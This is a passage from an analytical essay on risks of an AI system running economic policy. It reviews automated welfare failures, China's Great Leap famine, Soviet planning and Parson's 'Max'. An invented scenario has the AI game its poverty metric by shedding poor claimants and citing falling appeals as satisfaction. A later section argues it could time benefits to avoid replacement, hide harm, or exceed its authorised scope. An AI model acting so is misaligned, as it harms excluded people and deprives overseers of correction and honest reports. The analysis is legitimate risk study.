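The law then turned small errors into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years the tax authority and the courts held that a parent who could not prove the full contribution had no right to any benefit for that year. So a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its own share had to repay all of it. Even if the model's scores had been perfectly accurate, families like this one would still have faced full repayment.

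The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct in 2017, and journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents continued to pursue the matter. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had upheld it. The government resigned the next month, but compensating the families took years longer. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into state care, although that number does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

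O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, describes the Dutch system as a model narrowly instructed to maximise financial recovery, but not to protect due process. This description fits the institution better than the software. The model estimated which applications were likely to be wrong, and the people running the benefit decided how hard to pursue the money. O'Sullivan's point that the state gained when an accusation was right, while the family lost when it was wrong, also applies to those people.

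From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without an official having looked at the case. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a disputed $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants also alleged in court that MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks in that quarter, the same error that Robodebt made over a longer period.

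The agency ended these fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. It later reviewed about 40,000 findings made by the software alone and judged 85 per cent of them wrong. Of about 22,600 findings in which an official had also played a part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the officials helped. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, when some claimants had already waited most of a decade for compensation.

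### Fewer hours of care in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home help disabled people could receive, which had previously depended on a nurse's judgement. A nurse still visited and filled in a long assessment, but the algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in a category that determined their hours. People with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. Colin Lecher, who investigated the system for The Verge in 2018, described a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

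Some of the cuts were mistakes. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person had lost a foot. Lecher also reported that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Legal Aid lawyers uncovered these errors by taking the state to court and questioning the people responsible for the algorithm. Claimants could not have discovered the errors from their letters, which only gave a number of hours.

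In 2018, a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. The ruling did not settle how much care a person with a given disability needs. Even without bugs, the system could still have cut someone's hours too far for them to live safely at home if the state had set the hours for their category too low. The software was more at fault in Arkansas than in the Netherlands because its errors directly changed people's care, but the state chose the categories and decided to let them override a nurse's judgment.

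### South Africa's bank check

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help unemployed adults through the pandemic. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. The application process is almost entirely automated. Every month, the country's grants agency, SASSA, checks applicants against records of taxpayers, government employees, state-funded students, prisoners and people with unemployment insurance, according to a briefing by the Department of Social Development and SASSA (2022). The agency also asks banks whether money coming into the applicant's account exceeds a limit.

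The bank check counts every deposit as income. If a woman receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother, the check puts her above the current limit of R624 and she loses that month's grant. The South African government's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022) apply the limit to each bank account separately, so someone who receives R600 in each of two accounts passes the check with a total of R1,200.

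The agency learned of the trouble early. In September 2020, SASSA announced that it would reconsider the bank check after refusing about 1.9 million existing recipients in August. It said in the same statement that the country's auditor general had identified about 30,000 people who had received the grant without qualifying. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the 1.9 million may not have qualified either. But if even one in 50 refusals was wrong, the check excluded about 38,000 eligible people, more than the number the auditor general had found ineligible.

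The government nevertheless extended the bank check from people who appealed to everyone who applied. New regulations in April 2022 also lowered the income limit to R350 and required people to apply online and existing recipients to reapply. The number of recipients then fell by about half. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital application process (*Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, Wits University, 2026). The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) attributes it to the stricter eligibility criteria. The monthly figures suggest that both explanations are incomplete.

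| Month | Income limit | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | R595, applied only on appeal | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | R350 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| June 2022 | R350 | 11.4 million | 5.2 million | 46% |
| March 2023 | R624 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The June figures come from SAnews' *Social Development proposes amendment to R350 SRD grant regulations* (2022), and the others come from the judgment. The approval rate was the same in April as in March, so the immediate fall came from fewer people applying. This was partly because applications opened late in April, as Damons' *Seven million people have applied for the R350 grant since Saturday* (2022) reported.

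June gives a better comparison. If the approval rate had stayed at 69 per cent, 11.4 million applications would have produced about 7.9 million approvals. By this estimate, about 3 million of the 5.7 million fall in approvals since March came from fewer applications and about 2.7 million from a lower approval rate. The lower rate mostly reflects the bank check, which accounted for 86 per cent of refusals between April and August 2022, according to a parliamentary answer published by People's Assembly.

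That still does not show how much of the fall in approvals was due to the software and how much to the law. The bank check might have refused someone because they earned more than R350, as the law intended, or because the software counted a gift as earnings. The lower limit made both kinds of refusal more common. A one-off gift of R400 disqualified a person in June 2022 but not after the government raised the limit to R624 that August. In March 2023, with the bank check still operating, there were 8.3 million approvals. The limit therefore probably explains a large part of the fall, although approvals remained well below the level of March 2022.

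The evidence on errors is stronger than the evidence on the fall. In 2021, university researchers and a National Treasury team estimated that the database checks alone wrongly refused about 35 per cent of eligible applicants, because the unemployment data were one to two years old. The Institute for Economic Justice (2026), the think tank that brought the case, reported in slides that 71 per cent of refusals in its survey cited another source of income, but only 24.1 per cent of respondents had sufficient means. The institute has a stake in the outcome, and its figures are not an error rate for all applicants because its survey concentrated on people who had lost out.

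Appeals did little to correct these errors. The Independent Tribunal received about 3.6 million appeals for April to July 2022, according to another answer on People's Assembly. The rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so a woman who wanted to explain the R700 from her brother could not add his statement to her file. At the appeal hearing in 2026, the organisations challenging the rules said that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Before the new rules, the agency had approved more than 2.3 million requests for reconsideration in the six months to January 2022. If the 99 per cent figure is right, very few people could still get their payments restored by challenging a decision.

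### Budgets and the court

The government needed a smaller programme because its April 2022 budget covered 10.5 million people, while it estimated that about 18.3 million had insufficient means. The Institute for Economic Justice's *National scandal unfolds* (2022) says that the minister for social development attributed the tighter criteria to underfunding by the Treasury. The Treasury told the court that the checks existed to prevent fraud and waste, that a wider definition of income could cost up to R60 billion a year, and that nobody had lost a grant because the money ran out.

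Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards but found that these were designed to keep the number of recipients down. In January 2025, he declared the database checks, the bank checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so occasional gifts would no longer count. He also found the grant amount and the income limit unconstitutional because inflation had eroded them, and gave the government four months to produce a plan. A correctly programmed bank check would not have fixed the grant amount or the income limit, which were decisions about how much to spend.

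His judgment also describes a feedback effect that matters for any system that learns from administrative data. The checks kept eligible people out, so the agency spent less than its budget, and the Treasury then cut that budget from R44 billion to R36 billion and later to R33.6 billion. Low take-up looked like low need, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

The checks have continued since the ruling. In March 2025, the High Court allowed the government to appeal, according to Damons (2025) in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not given judgment by late November, as allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The Treasury has also made bank checks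 on several other grants a condition of the agency's funding. The agency must submit progress reports on savings and the number of grants it has reviewed, suspended or cancelled, according to GroundUp's *MPs not impressed with new SASSA verification process*, whose list of required figures does not include how many people lost a grant by mistake.

### Finding poor people in Togo

Togo used machine learning for the opposite purpose, to find people to pay. When the pandemic began, Togo had no register of poor households and could not survey the whole country. For the rural part of its emergency cash programme, Novissi, researchers surveyed a sample of people and trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. The programme used the model's estimates to choose recipients in the poorest districts.

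Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives in a 2022 article in *Nature*, measuring exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom a programme fails to reach. The phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that would have used a full register of households. It missed roughly half of the poorest people, and nobody without access to a phone could receive the money.

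On balance, the system was useful because the realistic alternatives were worse. Its errors also did less damage than those in Australia or Michigan. A poor family that the model wrongly excluded went without help it badly needed, but the government did not demand money from the family or accuse it of fraud. The programme was also temporary, so no family's income depended permanently on the model's decisions.

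The same researchers later ran a trial that randomised who received the payments. Surveys showed that the cash improved food security and mental health, but wellbeing estimates made from phone data with similar methods did not detect these improvements. The phone model could therefore help distinguish poorer people from richer ones without showing whether a payment had made anyone better off. An AI economic manager would need to detect such changes to judge its policies. If it relied on phone data like Togo's, it could conclude that the payments were worthless and end them.

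### From fixed rules to an optimiser

Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African checks show that a simple rule can harm a large share of the people it covers within months. This evidence supports the concern about population-level harm and doesn't depend on assumptions about advanced AI.

The cases also suggest that even a good appeals system may protect people less than expected. Australian tribunals ruled correctly, but the department did not apply their rulings to other people. South Africa's tribunal received millions of appeals under rules that prevented it from considering the relevant facts. An AI economic manager that learned from successful appeals would treat a year with few of them as evidence that its decisions were sound, even if people had stopped appealing because they had no hope of winning.

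None of these systems searched for harmful policies, however. The Robodebt calculation did not adjust itself to raise more money, and the South African bank check did not learn to refuse people because refusals saved money. The Dutch model learned from data, but it learned to predict which applications contained errors, and did not choose the penalty. Where savings influenced policy, they did so through decisions by ministers and officials. They could tolerate an error for years if it saved money, and would probably have noticed a payment error sooner if it cost money. An AI economic manager scored on public spending could develop the same bias by trial and error, but these cases do not show whether it would.

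These five cases are also all scandals, so they cannot show how often automation goes badly wrong. Governments calculate enormous numbers of tax bills and pensions by computer without a scandal. The cases are better evidence of how long a government can take to stop after automation has gone wrong. South Africa's regulations date from April 2022, and more than four and a half years later the courts had not finished deciding whether they were lawful. An AI economic manager that revised its rules every year would have done so four times by then.

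## Could the harm become catastrophic?

A catastrophe here means mass death, destitution that lasts for years, or the permanent loss of people's control over economic policy. These harms are harder to reverse than Robodebt's false debts, which Australia could cancel once it admitted the mistake.

Turchin and Denkenberger use a much stricter definition of catastrophe in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, so a famine that killed tens of millions of people in one country would not qualify. None of the several dozen AI catastrophes they describe involves an AI economic manager. The nearest are an automated market economy that no longer needs people, a worldwide surveillance state, a large AI system that merges with government, and an AI with a badly worded benevolent goal. The last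 category includes a system that takes its instructions literally and one that misunderstands who counts as human, which resemble the errors an economic manager could make with a poverty target. The absence of an economic manager from the list is weak evidence of safety, because Turchin and Denkenberger classify systems by how powerful they are and what causes the disaster, not by the job they do.

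### What turns an error into a catastrophe

A bad tax or benefit decision usually does limited damage because people fall back on savings or relatives, officials notice the results, and some of those affected leave. Eventually a court or an election changes the policy. Most of these protections have to fail together for the harm to become catastrophic.

Catastrophic harm is more likely if the system has wide authority, because one error then reaches everyone at once. It is also more likely if households depend on the system's payments and have little else to live on, if reports of the damage arrive late or are false, if people cannot escape by moving, trading or finding help elsewhere, and if those who know about the error cannot get it corrected quickly.

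The automated benefit systems in Australia and South Africa met some of these conditions, since misleading figures and slow correction let their errors continue for years. But each ran only one programme, and the people it rejected could still look for work, borrow money, buy food and travel. China met all five conditions between 1958 and 1961 without an automated system.

### The Great Leap Forward

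In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The state already controlled food production and distribution, and had banned private grain markets. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, which had only the grain left after the government took its share, and they could not legally move away. When the kitchens ran out of food, people starved (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

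Local officials won favour by reporting huge harvests. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat crop equivalent to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By 5 September the record claim for rice, from Guangdong, was an absurd 450 tonnes a hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), compares reported with actual harvests in 22 provinces that year and finds that all of them exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13 per cent, while Shandong reported about four times its actual harvest. A quota of a quarter of Shandong's reported harvest would have been slightly more than everything it grew.

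The leaders knew the reports were inflated and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture gave Mao what he considered a cautious estimate of 425 million tons for the national harvest, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Believing they had a surplus, the leaders cut the area sown with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959 and exported 4.16 million tons. By Meng and colleagues' calorie figures, those exports could in principle have kept about 50 million people alive for a year.

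Other ways of finding out about the famine had stopped working. There was no grain market, so prices could not rise when food ran short. Newspapers celebrated record crops, and local officials staged leaders' tours of the countryside. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in 1959, and Mao purged him. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of archival documents, describes a county party secretary in Guizhou who ordered the police to hold back 100 letters. One of them, addressed to Mao, reported mass starvation, and its author ended up doing hard labour. *Tombstone* (London Review of Books) says that militiamen stopped, arrested and beat most of the people who tried to flee to the cities.

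Nobody knows how many people died, but even the lowest of these estimates is 16.5 million. Meng and colleagues cite that figure (Coale, 1981), along with 30 million (Banister, 1987) and 45 million (Dikötter, 2010). ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* adds the journalist Yang Jisheng's figure of 35 million and notes that many of the deaths were violent, because officials beat people suspected of hoarding grain or trying to leave. Fan and colleagues count deaths above the average rate for 1955 to 1957. Their yearly figures add up to about 17 million, including 10 million in 1960 alone.

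### Bad data, rigid rules or indifference?

Economists and historians disagree about why the government kept taking grain from starving provinces, and the answer affects how much better data should reassure us. Fan and colleagues blame false information. They compare how much grain Beijing decided to take out of each province with how much provincial officials decided to sell back to hungry peasants. In 1959 the provincial officials were already selling back more grain where the famine was worse. Beijing did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, which suggests that it did not know which they were.

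Meng and colleagues put more weight on the quotas. They calculate that after the 1959 harvest, rural areas as a whole kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times what people needed to stay alive, but the food was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person, the opposite of what a simple crop failure would cause.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two districts each need 100 tonnes of grain to feed their people. Planners expect them to grow 200 and 110 tonnes, so they set quotas in advance of 100 and 10 tonnes respectively. Both harvests then come in 15 per cent below expectations. The more productive district grows 170 tonnes, hands over 100 and keeps 70. The other grows 93.5, hands over 10 and keeps 83.5. The district that grew more grain is left with less to eat, because the quotas do not fall with the harvest.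 Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were not always so rigid. After floods in 1954, the central government lowered the quota for Hubei province and sent it grain. They think the government did not adjust the quotas in 1959 and 1960 because it had not heard that it needed to.

An AI economic manager could correct an outdated forecast much faster than Mao's planners could. It would have more trouble with figures distorted by incentives it had set. If it judged local offices by their results, their staff would have the same reason to exaggerate as the officials in Shandong had. Discounting the reports might not help, since China's leaders did that and their estimate was still about twice the real harvest.

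Better data would have done little if Mao already knew enough about conditions in the countryside. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports on them. At a meeting in March 1959, Mao said it was better to "let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein takes this as hyperbole, because Mao showed concern about starvation on other occasions, but thinks it may have encouraged subordinates to take grain from people who then died. In an earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that Mao condemned the campaign's deadly effects in late 1958, then wilfully ignored that lesson when he revived the campaign the following year.

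These accounts are partly compatible. Mao could have lacked accurate figures in 1960 because he had punished people who brought him bad news. That October he received a frank report from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people had died, and ordered investigations. Most of the campaign's policies were gone within about a year. Accurate information did lead to a change in policy, but only after most of the deaths had occurred.

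### Would a free press and elections prevent it?

The economist Amartya Sen states in *Insurance Against Famine* (Sen, 1998) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. Newspapers inform the government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. In 1960, China had neither a free press nor democratic elections.

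Sen thinks that famines are easy to prevent if a government seriously tries, and that a government facing elections and press criticism cannot help but try. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, contrasts this claim with the 1966–67 famine in Bihar, in democratic India. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* accepts that famines declined in India as freedom of expression improved after independence, and treats Bihar as an exception. It cites the political scientists Plümper and Neumayer, who argued that the government failed to act on a well-publicised problem because the people affected were few and had little political influence.

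Malawi's 2002 famine is another difficult case for Sen's theory. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) argues that the theory cannot explain it, because Malawi had pluralistic institutions. The number of deaths is disputed, and by one count it was below a thousand, so a defender of Sen could say that the famine was not substantial. Whether the theory holds also depends on what counts as a democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe qualified, despite the harassment of journalists, because its newspapers would have reported a famine.

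Sen's claim still holds as a strong tendency despite these objections. None of the exceptions approaches the scale of China's famine, which is good reason to think an AI economic manager in a democracy would be unlikely to cause mass death. Democracy gives less protection against lasting destitution among a minority, because voters and journalists have to see the harm, connect it to the policy and care about the people suffering it. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism for three years before the government gave up income averaging.

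### A hypothetical case: the poverty target

The following scenario is invented. It is set in a democracy of 20 million people, where the government measures poverty using a national register of households.

In January 2031 parliament gives an AI economic manager control of benefit rates and eligibility checks, and instructs it to cut measured poverty at the lowest cost. Three million people are below the poverty line. In its first year the manager raises child benefit, which lifts 600,000 of them above the line, and ministers are rightly pleased.

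In March 2032 the manager tests a stricter monthly identity check in one region. People who miss a check lose their payments and drop off the register. Most of them are poor, so measured poverty and spending both fall in that region. Both changes raise the manager's score, and in January 2033 it extends the check to the whole country. Within a year, 600,000 poor people have dropped off the register.

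In early 2034 the finance ministry sees that the manager has underspent and cuts its budget. The manager responds by giving people less time to complete the check, and another 600,000 leave the register. Only registered people can appeal, so appeals fall too, and the manager reports this in its annual report as a sign that people are satisfied.

| January | People on the register | Measured poverty | Actual poverty | Poor people without payments |
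|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20 million | 15% | 15% | None |
| 2032 | 20 million | 12% | 12% | None |
| 2034 | 19.4 million | 9.3% | 12% | 600,000 |
| 2035 | 18.8 million | 6.4% | 12% | 1.2 million |

In the winter of 2035 food prices rise sharply. The manager sends an emergency payment to every poor household on the register within two days, but 1.2 million people who are not on it get nothing. If the shock raises their death rate by one percentage point over the following year, 12,000 more of them die. The death certificates give causes such as pneumonia and heart failure, and nobody compares them with a list of former claimants until 2037.

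Several of these steps have precedents in South Africa, where checks kept eligible people from receiving the grant and the Treasury then cut its budget. There is no known case in government of an optimiser finding such a check by trial and error and extending it because it improves the score.

By 2037 the scenario has led to lasting destitution and many deaths, but it is still far from a famine. Most of the excluded people can earn a little, and some have relatives who help. Charities can open food banks because nobody has banned the sale of food, and reporters can visit them. Deaths could reach the hundreds of thousands only if the food shock were much worse and these other sources of help also failed.

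A good household survey would also expose the gap between 6.4 and 12 per cent, if the government still paid for one. But the excluded people are only 6 per cent of the population, and everyone else sees falling poverty figures and lower public spending. Plümper and Neumayer's explanation of Bihar suggests that publicity alone might not be enough.

### When a system protects its position

The manager in this scenario does nothing to defend itself. If parliament changed the manager's objective in 2034, it would pursue the new one. A more capable system might try to prevent the change, which would make permanent loss of control more likely.

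The reason to expect this is the instrumental-goals argument. An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when people seek money to buy food. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. A system will usually achieve less of its current objective if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. A system that is good at planning therefore has a reason to avoid both, even if nobody designed it to care about its own survival.

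Suppose ministers will decide in December whether to replace a manager's objective for the next ten years. With its present objective, the manager would score 10 points a year. With a new objective, its policies would score only 4 points a year by the old standard. If the chance of replacement is 50 per cent, its expected total over the decade is 70 points. Suppose the manager could also time a benefit increase to please ministers just before they decide. It loses 2 points by doing this but lowers the chance of replacement to 10 per cent, which raises the expected total to 92. An optimiser that compares these totals will choose the well-timed increase.

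The argument holds only if the manager looks beyond December, because a system scored only on this year would lose 2 points and gain nothing. The manager must also be able to predict its own replacement and have some action that affects it. The AI Economist's planner could only set tax rates in a simulation, so it could not influence whether researchers switched it off. The incentive also disappears if a system puts the ministers' right to change its objective above the objective itself, but writing a better poverty target is not enough to produce such a system.

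A good objective does not remove an AI's incentive to keep power. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a self-improving AI under threat of shutdown to behave in much the same way at first whether its final goal is benevolent or absurd, because it must first secure its position. They also think an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that hides from them. An economic manager might therefore provide reliable service and popular benefits while ministries closed the offices that could replace it. Each step would look like ordinary good administration. This would also be hard to distinguish from a slower process in which no system is trying to keep power, but people lose influence because the economy needs them less.

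There is little evidence that current systems would do this in government. In 2026, developers reported that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. This shows that such limits can fail, but not that an economic manager would defend its position.

### The objection that a tax system is too narrow

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems pose little threat of catastrophe as long as they are confined to "small worlds", meaning narrow settings with a limited range of outcomes. He describes narrow AI as very smart agents in very simple situations, and calls existential risk from AI science fiction, although he accepts that AI still raises safety problems. His paper is not about tax systems, but the point applies to them, since a program whose only output is seven tax rates cannot read a minister's email, alter a death record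 or close a border.

The program could still choose terrible tax rates. The government would struggle to pay pensions if every rate were zero, and people would have little reason to earn a taxable income if every rate were 100 per cent. But employers and taxpayers would notice within weeks, and the program could do nothing to stop officials restoring the old rates. The objection seems right as a reply to the idea that such a program would seize control of economic policy.

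It is less convincing as an argument that a narrow system cannot contribute to mass death. China's grain quota was also just a number for each province. Officials supplied the false reports, the militia stopped people from leaving, and Mao punished his critics. A program that set the quotas would have needed no wider abilities to contribute to the deaths. A government that already hid bad results and trapped its population could turn a narrow system's mistake into a catastrophe, though such a government would be dangerous even without AI.

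Naudé's own account of decision-making also shows a gap. In the standard model, an agent chooses the option $L$ that maximises its expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U(L)]$, and the calculation ignores effects on anyone else. To include them, it would have to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U(L) - C(L)],$$

where $C(L)$ is the cost to others. Naudé calls taking account of these unintended consequences a formidable problem. A tax program may have a small world inside it, with seven brackets and a revenue forecast, but its decisions affect millions of households that the model describes only crudely.

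The answer changes if the manager is a general agent that can write rules, send letters, edit databases and brief ministers as well as calculate rates. In China, it took people to hide the deaths and block the complaints. A general agent in charge of payments and records could do some of this itself, either because hiding harm would raise its score or because bad news might lead ministers to replace it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a large AI system that merges with government structures without needing to improve itself, and think it could become the basis of a repressive state that eventually no longer needs people. They do not estimate how likely this is, and leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work.

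Much would depend on whether people could still report harm without going through the agent. When officials in one Sichuan county blocked letters about the famine, some villagers walked to other counties to post them. If a single agent handled complaints for the whole country, claimants would need a newspaper, a court or an independent office that kept its own records.

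## How does this differ from leaving the economy to planners, markets or companies?

In most countries, markets set most prices and wages, companies plan their own production, and elected governments set taxes and benefits. An AI economic manager would make these decisions instead. In the Soviet Union, planning ministries made most of them. Markets, companies, governments and planners have all harmed large numbers of people at some time, so an AI manager's faults should be compared with theirs.

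| | What it optimises | What information it uses | Who can correct it | Can people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI economic manager | A stated objective, such as a lower poverty rate | Tax returns, benefit records, surveys, and responses to its earlier changes | Whoever has the power to override it | Only by emigrating or working unrecorded |
| Planning ministry | Output targets from political leaders | Reports from the factories and farms it directs | Political leaders | Only by emigrating, if the state allows it, or by trading illegally |
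| Market | Nothing as a whole, since buyers and sellers have separate aims | Prices, and what people know about their own circumstances | Rival sellers, and governments through law | They can change seller or employer, but still have to buy food and housing |
| Profit-seeking company | Profit | Its accounts, sales and customer data | Owners, customers, regulators and courts | Usually, unless it has no real competitor |

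A market can produce good results without optimising anything as a whole. Economists have proved that under perfect competition, with full information and no side effects on other people, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But Parson (2020) points out in *Max*, a thought experiment about an economy run by AI, that this standard ignores distribution. An economy can meet it even if one person owns nearly everything.

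An AI economic manager would leave most prices to the market and change only taxes and benefits, whereas a planning ministry replaces the market. Economists have argued for a century about whether central planning can work.

### The socialist calculation debate

In the early 1920s the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that central planning would fail however capable the planners were. Suppose they must choose between a steel bridge and a concrete one. In a market economy, an engineer compares the two costs in money, and each cost reflects what other buyers would pay for the same materials. If the state owns all the steel and concrete and nobody trades them, these materials have no prices, so the planners cannot tell which bridge uses up more of what people could otherwise have had.

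The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would announce a price, see whether there was a shortage or a surplus, and adjust:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,[D(p_t) - S(p_t)],$$

where $D$ is the amount buyers want at the price $p_t$, $S$ is the amount producers offer, and $k$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that at a price of 8, factories want 120 tonnes of steel and mills offer 80. If the planners raise the price by 1 for every 40 tonnes of shortage, the price goes to 9. Factories then want 110 tonnes and mills offer 90, so the price goes to 9.5. It ends up close to 10, where both sides want 100 tonnes.

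In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that even if planners could match the market in theory, they could not in practice, because the facts they needed were too numerous, too local and too quick to change. Parson's example of such a fact is day-old muffins selling at half price. Lange's reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy. Neither side could prove its case, because each relied on a guess about future technology.

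Computing power resolves part of Hayek's objection. Human planners had to set uniform terms for long periods, but a powerful AI system could vary them by place and update them minute by minute. Parson also thinks much of the data about production now exists, since large companies such as Amazon already use algorithms to direct huge supply chains.

Other parts of the objection have little to do with computing. A factory manager who knows that a machine could produce a fifth more may gain by keeping quiet about it, and a faster computer cannot use a fact that nobody has reported. Some facts do not exist until people make a choice. A woman may not know how much pay would persuade her to leave her elderly father for a job in another town until she has a real offer. An AI system could estimate the figure from people like her, but it would miss whatever made her different. Parson keeps consumer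 choice in his AI-run economy partly because the system may have no other way to learn what people want.

An AI economic manager would avoid the strongest form of Hayek's objection by leaving prices alone. But it would also need to know how badly people need help, and prices are a poor guide to that. A man who cannot afford insulin buys none, so in the sales figures he looks like someone who doesn't need it. Administrative records can be a poor guide too. South Africa's bank check showed that R700 had arrived in a woman's account, but not that the money was for her mother's medicine.

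### Soviet plan targets

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output by weight. This example is better supported than the best-known story about Soviet planning, in which a factory with a target in tonnes met it by making one gigantic nail. That story seems to come from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* rather than from a real factory.

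The more serious problem was that targets discouraged honest reporting. In the 1950s, the economist Joseph Berliner studied interviews with managers who had left the Soviet Union and described how managers there hid spare capacity and asked for more materials than they needed. Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year and its target is 100. If it makes 120, it earns a bonus, but next year's target may rise to 120. Making 102 still earns the bonus and keeps next year's target easy to meet. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

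An AI manager that learns from people's responses could keep taking more from them without anyone intending it. If a benefit cut of £10 a week causes no measurable hardship, the manager has evidence that a further cut would be safe. A family that copes by skipping meals would be better off if its difficulties showed up in the figures immediately, because the manager would then have less reason to cut again. Likewise, if taxpayers work harder after a tax rise, the manager has evidence that it can raise the rate again.

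Soviet experience is only partly relevant, though. Soviet planners tried to direct managers who gamed their targets, whereas an AI economic manager would do the optimising itself and might find ways to meet a bad target that no factory manager would have thought of. The Soviet state also restricted emigration and punished critics, as China did during the Great Leap Forward, so bad targets only partly explain the harm that planning did.

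### An economy directed by Max

"Max" is Parson's name for an AI system with unlimited computing power that runs the economy. He assumes unlimited computing power to find out which problems would remain. People still choose what to buy, goods are still scarce, and many people have jobs, mostly in firms. Parson considers three versions.

Quantity Max tells every firm what materials it will receive and how much to produce. Parson rejects it because, even if all the quantities add up perfectly, managers can lower quality, steal supplies or mistreat workers while still meeting the quota. Price Max sets every price and leaves firms to organise themselves, which gives managers better incentives. But it has to gather all the information that markets produce, and the state has to suppress any trade at other prices.

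Parson prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy before they commit. If a load of cement costs £100 to make and sells for £100, but making it does £30 of damage to other people, the buyer pays £130. A builder who values the cement at only £110 will no longer buy it, which is the right result because its full cost is £130.

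Parson sees several benefits. Max could correct the price of everything that harms or helps third parties, from fossil fuels to nursing, and remove the excess profits that companies make when they have little competition. It could collect tax without preventing worthwhile trades. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £50 for a chair and the seller would accept £30. A flat tax of £25 would stop the sale. If Max knew both figures, it could take £10 and both people would still gain. It could also reduce inequality a little with every sale by charging poorer buyers less and paying poorer sellers more.

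That last form of tax has a weakness similar to the ratchet. If people know that Max taxes whatever they gain from a trade, they have a reason to hide how much they want it. The seller may be able to accept £30 only because she spent years learning to make chairs efficiently. If Max takes most of the gain, fewer people will bother to learn such skills.

Parson worries mostly about power. If Max can charge a firm for making its workers miserable, it can also charge people for being grumpy or for belonging to an unpopular religion. It would control what people earned and the terms on which they could buy anything, which Parson thinks could amount to "individualized tyranny". He regards capture as the greatest risk in choosing Max's objective, because anyone who could alter the objective even slightly would have unprecedented power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide what they had done.

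His remedy is to reduce the political decision to roughly four numbers, which a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set. The numbers represent how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how much consumption matters compared with things like the environment. Voters could sensibly debate these. But Parson admits that many technical steps lie between the four numbers and Max's decisions, and that people could quietly influence those steps. For instance, the rule about who counts as a resident is not one of the four numbers.

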